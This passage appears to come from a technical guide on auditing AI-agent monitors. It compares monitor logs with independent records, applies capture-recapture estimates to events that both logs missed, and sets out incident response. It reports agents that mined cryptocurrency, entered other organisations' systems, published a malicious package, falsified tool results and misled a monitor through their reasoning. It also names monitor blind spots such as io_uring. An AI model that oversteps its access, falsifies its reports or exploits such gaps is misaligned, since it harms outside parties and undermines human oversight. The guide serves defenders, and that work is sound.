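| After the vendor's corrections | 41 | 41 | 100% | 98% |

The company could repeat its 41 tests every hour without finding the script, because none of the tests uses it. It might find the script by comparing the monitor's log with a separate record of disk changes, because some file changes would have no matching entry in the log.

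## Checking the monitor against independent records

None of the company's tests covered the plugin's script. To find a gap like this, an operator has to start from the effects and check whether the monitor recorded an action that explains each one. An effect with no matching action suggests that the monitor missed something.

### Records that don't depend on the monitor

The record used to check the monitor should come from a source that doesn't rely on the monitor's hooks, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter it. Most organisations already keep several records that qualify.

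| Record | Effects it contains | What to look for in the monitor's log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow log from a router or cloud provider | Time, addresses and amount of data for each connection | The program that opened the connection | Has no content |
| Comparison of two disk snapshots | Files that appeared, changed or disappeared | A write to each file | Misses files that a program created and deleted in between |
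| Cloud bill or usage report | Machines, storage and paid requests | The action that ordered them | Arrives late and combines many actions |
| Log of a service that the agent contacted | Requests made with the agent's account | A tool call or connection at that time | The service may not keep it or share it |

These records help catch activity that goes through new interfaces because they don't depend on how a program made its request. Whether a program sends data through an ordinary system call, io_uring or an interface Linux adds later, the data has to cross the network to reach another machine. guardscope's kernel sensor served a similar purpose, but it also relied on hooks, so it could share a blind spot with another kernel monitor.

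Suppose a router records 312 outgoing connections from the agent's machine in one day, and the monitor has a matching action for 305 of them. Of the other seven, four come from the operating system checking for updates and two come from the monitor sending its own logs to another machine. Nobody can explain the last one, so the company should investigate it. The company can add the six harmless connections to a list of expected traffic, but each entry should specify both the program and the destination, because a rule that ignores everything sent to a large cloud provider would probably hide the connections that matter most.

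Matching records by time alone doesn't work well. If the agent opens a connection every few seconds, a one-minute window will match almost anything. If the window is very short, a small difference between two clocks will produce false alarms. Synchronising the clocks and also matching the destination, the file path or the amount of data works better. The agent should have its own account on every service it uses, because otherwise its requests can't be distinguished in the service's log from those of the employee it works for.

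Some actions will have no matching effect in the other record. Usually the action failed or a control blocked it, but that record may also be incomplete. The harmless test actions from the upgrade procedure can also help find such gaps. If a test sends data to a known address and the flow log doesn't contain the connection, a missing entry in that log is only weak evidence that no connection was made.

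### Estimating what both records missed

Comparing two records shows which events appear in only one of them, but not which events are missing from both. Ecologists have the same problem when they count animals, and often use the Lincoln-Petersen formula to estimate the total. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) traces the formula to Petersen's work in 1896.

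Suppose monitor A logs 900 events and monitor B logs 800, and 760 events appear in both logs. Together, the monitors have seen 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different events. Monitor A recorded 760 of B's 800 events, or 95%. If B's events are a fair sample of everything that happened, A also recorded 95% of everything, so the total is about 900 ÷ 0.95, or 947. The formula does this in one step:

Estimated total = (events in A × events in B) ÷ events in both = (900 × 800) ÷ 760 ≈ 947

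| | Recorded by B | Not recorded by B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by A | 760 | 140 |
| Not recorded by A | 40 | About 7 (estimated) |

The formula assumes that the two monitors are independent, meaning that A is equally likely to record an event whether or not B recorded it. If both use the same kind of hook, this assumption fails, and the formula estimates only the number of events that pass through that hook. Suppose both monitors watch ordinary system calls, and the agent makes another 253 changes through io_uring. Neither monitor records them, so the counts of 900, 800 and 760 and the estimate of 947 stay the same. The true total is now 1,200, so A has recorded 75% of the changes, not the 95% that the estimate implies.

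Two identical monitors would be even more misleading, because they would record the same events and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed events. When two monitors' records match exactly, both may be complete or both may have the same blind spot.

*On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) expresses the relationship between two lists as a ratio, ψ. For the monitors, ψ is the number of events in both logs times the number in neither, divided by the product of the two counts of events found in only one log. If the monitors are independent, ψ is 1. With 760 events in both logs, and 140 and 40 in only one, the number that both monitors missed is ψ × (140 × 40 ÷ 760), or about 7.4 times ψ.

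| ψ | Missed by both | Estimated total | Share recorded by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 947 | 95% |
| 5 | 37 | 977 | 92% |
| 35 | 258 | 1,198 | 75% |

All three rows fit the logs equally well, because the logs contain no information about ψ. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every estimate of the number of unseen cases needs an assumption about how they relate to the seen ones, and that the data can't test this assumption. It recommends producing no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption. An operator should apply the same standard before putting a figure such as "95% coverage" in a report.

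The 2014 paper distinguishes dependence caused by shared information between the lists from dependence caused by the events themselves. In agent monitoring, the first can occur when one product forwards its events to another, and the second when a very short process is difficult for any monitor to catch. In either case ψ is likely to be above 1, which makes the estimate too low. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) reports that researchers often find this positive dependence in disease surveillance.

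Monitors that specialise in different actions make the formula overestimate the total. In guardscope's test, the seven actions that ActPlane checked didn't overlap with the seven that the harness and gateway checked, so the formula would divide by zero. With an overlap of one, it would estimate 49 actions, although the test had only 15. Separate estimates for file changes, connections and tool calls can reduce this problem, because the monitors are more likely to be independent within one kind of action, but they don't help with an interface that neither monitor covers.

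Matching mistakes also distort the estimate. If clock differences prevent the operator from matching 40 of the 760 shared events, the overlap falls to 720 and the estimate rises to 1,000, even though the agent took no additional actions.

The 40 events that only B recorded are more useful than the estimate. Each is a real action that A missed, and the operator can find out which interface it used. If all 40 came from one program, the operator has probably found a blind spot.

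### Which record revealed the behaviour

In several recent incidents, AI agents took harmful or unauthorised actions during training or testing. The organisations involved have published enough detail for readers to tell which record first revealed the behaviour.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba team trained ROME, a model for agent tasks. The team first learned of a problem when Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The team initially treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its system records and training traces, and found that the unusual traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and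 running code. The team confirmed from the model's logs that the agent had started the actions.

The firewall alerts therefore came first. But the agent's tool calls were in the logs all along, so this wasn't strictly a blind spot. The team noticed nothing wrong in the logs until an independent record showed them what time to check. Some of the activity used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, so a usage report might also have revealed it eventually.

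Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began a review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic searched the transcripts of 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

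Independent records of the effects existed. PyPI, the public repository for Python software, had automatically removed a malicious package that one of the models had published, but nobody connected this with Anthropic's tests at the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that it and its testing partner could have reviewed network logs more thoroughly. Comparing those logs with the stated rule against internet access might have revealed the incidents months earlier.

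Anthropic added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those transcripts contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Because every stage used transcripts, it couldn't find an effect that left no trace in them.

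The same assessment shows why a judge shouldn't rely on the agent's own account. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the transcript of the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Tool results aren't always reliable either. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts examined after the OpenAI incident contained tool results that agents had deliberately falsified.

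On July 28, general security monitoring at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged data leaving a test system, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and eventually found 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, going back to July 25. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so an outside connection wasn't suspicious in itself. An unusual kind of connection triggered the alert, and AISI concluded that monitoring designed for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner.

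In the OpenAI case, the affected service, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion first. It found the intrusion through its own security records, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, but didn't yet know who operated the agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's alert came on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face a day later. An OpenAI team had noticed some related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant it was.

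| Incident | Record that first revealed it | Who held the record |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Alibaba Cloud |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Transcripts, searched after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Transcripts that the first search had missed | Anthropic |
| AISI | General network monitoring | AISI |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Security records of the affected service | Hugging Face |

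This table is a poor basis for estimating how often independent records catch an agent, because it includes only incidents that were noticed and made public. It may also make network records look more effective than they are, because an action that reaches another organisation has more chances of being noticed than a changed file on a local disk.

The incidents support routinely comparing the records that different teams keep. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to monitor the model's thinking, actions and network activity together during a test, and to confirm before each test that the environment is isolated. The incidents are not evidence that agents often escape monitors through new kernel interfaces, since all of them could have happened without one. The agents mostly acted through network access that somebody had left open or that the agents had obtained, and at least in the ROME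 and Anthropic cases, the logs contained the relevant actions.

### Monitors on separate hardware

An independent record is less useful if the agent can change it. Some vendors therefore put a monitor on a separate processor inside the same server. An agent that takes over the server's operating system doesn't automatically control that processor.

In September, NVIDIA (2026) announced a design of this kind in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*. The agent runs on the server's main processor inside OpenShell, a software sandbox. A second system, Sentry, runs on a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor and memory. The card sits on the server's only path to the model, so every request from the agent to the model must pass through it.

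In October, NVIDIA (2026) gave more detail in *Inside NVIDIA Sentry*. Sentry's gateway decrypts the agent's traffic and checks each request against the operator's rules. Another part reads the server's memory from outside to find out what is running there. NVIDIA states that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds and that its records are tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to them are detectable. These are the vendor's own claims about a new product.

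The network view is the design's main advantage, because it doesn't depend on hooks in the server's kernel. A company could compare Sentry's records with a kernel monitor's and have good reason to think the two don't share a gap.

Encryption limits what the gateway can read. The gateway can decrypt a connection only if the agent's software accepts it as an intermediary. If a program encrypts its data separately before sending it, the gateway can still record the destination, time and amount of data, but it can't read the content. An operator can have the gateway refuse connections it can't decrypt, although this may break some legitimate programs.

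Actions that stay on the server are a bigger problem, because a script that deletes a local file doesn't need to send anything over the network. Reading the server's memory may help, but it has the same weaknesses as introspection from a hypervisor. Memory is also a better source for what is running than for every change to a disk, so disk snapshots would be a useful addition.

Being the "only path to the model" doesn't make Sentry the only path out of the server. If the server has another network card, or the agent can get a different machine to act for it, some effects will never pass through Sentry. The operator has to close those paths or monitor them separately.

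Neither guardscope's runs nor Ghosh's tests of a virtual machine's boundary involved separate hardware, so they don't show how well separate hardware works. A buyer should ask NVIDIA for results from an outside tester who replayed a known set of actions, including local file changes, and reported which ones Sentry recorded. If no such results are available, the buyer can run a small version of this test with the test actions it already has.

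### Responding to an unmatched effect

Suppose the company with the coding agent starts comparing nightly snapshots of the machine's whole disk with its monitors' logs. Nine days after the upgrade, it finds a changed settings file with no matching action in the logs. A harmless background process may have changed the file, but the company should treat the mismatch as a possible blind spot until someone explains it.

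The company should preserve the records before doing anything that could destroy them. Deleting a container can remove its files, and stopping a program erases its memory. The company should pause the container if it can, then copy the snapshots, transcripts and network logs somewhere the agent's accounts can't write. It should also note any differences between the systems' clocks, because the investigation will depend on the order of events.

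Next, it should limit what the agent can do. If the effect might be causing harm, it must do this without waiting for a complete copy of the records. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Pausing the agent may not be enough, because a copied password or access token will still work elsewhere. Hugging Face therefore revoked and replaced the affected credentials. For a single changed settings file, pausing the agent and blocking its outgoing connections is probably enough at first.

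To find the interface, the company can look for what the unmatched effects have in common. Its snapshots contain 23 unmatched changes, and the files' timestamps all fall within a few seconds of the end of a session. This suggests that the harness does something when a session closes that causes the changes, and somebody finds the plugin's script in a settings file. The timing alone doesn't confirm that the script is the cause, so the company runs it on a test machine and gets the same change, again with no entry in either monitor's log.

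An agent restarted as soon as the visible problem stops may cause the same problem again. In early July, OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service that its agents had misused, then resumed its tests. By July 8, agents had regained internet access and were communicating through the service again. OpenAI writes that it hadn't yet understood the wider implications of what had happened. The company with the coding agent should keep the feature switched off until it has moved the script inside the monitored container or found another way to record it.

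The script also needs a row in the inventory, a test and an owner. The inventory now lists 42 interfaces, and the monitors observe 41 of them, so reported coverage falls from 100% to 98%. A manager who sees only the percentage should know that the monitors haven't become any worse.

Finally, the company has to search the snapshots for earlier cases of the same effect, starting from the date of the upgrade, because the monitor's own log never recorded the script. It also has to check other machines with the same plugin. For large collections, it can follow Anthropic's search, which used a simple scan to reduce the number of transcripts before a more careful review. Given Anthropic's earlier omission, the company should count the files first and confirm that the search covered all of them.

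A language model can help if there are too many events for people to read, but the company should test one in advance. When Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the safeguards of commercial models blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead and finished in hours.

The company can search only as far back as its independent records go. If it keeps 30 days of snapshots, it can check all nine days since the upgrade, but if it keeps only a week, it would have to record the first two days as unknown. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so a company would need to keep its records for at least seven months to do the same.
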